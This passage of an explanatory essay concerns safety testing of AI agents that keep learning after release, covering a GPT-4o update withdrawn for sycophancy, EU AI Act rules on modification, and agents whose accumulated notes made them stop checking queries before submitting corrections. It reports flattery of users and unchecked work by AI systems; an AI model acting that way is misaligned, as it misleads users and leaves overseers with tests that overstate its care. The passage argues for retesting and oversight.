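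Even then, tests can miss a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that its automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked positive. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. If each user's copy had learned separately, OpenAI would have had no single version to withdraw.

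Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified after release. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This rule works for a robot that only re-estimates its load within known limits, because its makers can test its policy across the whole range. It works much less well for OaK, because an agent that invents its own concepts and skills may change in ways that nobody could specify beforehand.

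An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. In the database tasks, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with records of past attempts in their context increasingly submitted corrections without first running a query. On the final task of one sequence, the unadapted agent ran a query first in all 16 attempts, and the agent with records did so in none. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of this checking. Without it, a safety test of the original agent would have overstated how carefully the later one worked. Developers therefore need to retest agents that accumulate notes as well as those that update their weights.

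Few companies could afford 1.5 million real trips after every round of learning, so most would have to do much of this testing in simulation. An agent that learned from the real world because its simulator was incomplete would then depend on a simulator to show that it was still safe. If that simulator lacked the mechanism the agent had just learned about, the test couldn't show whether the agent had learned it correctly.
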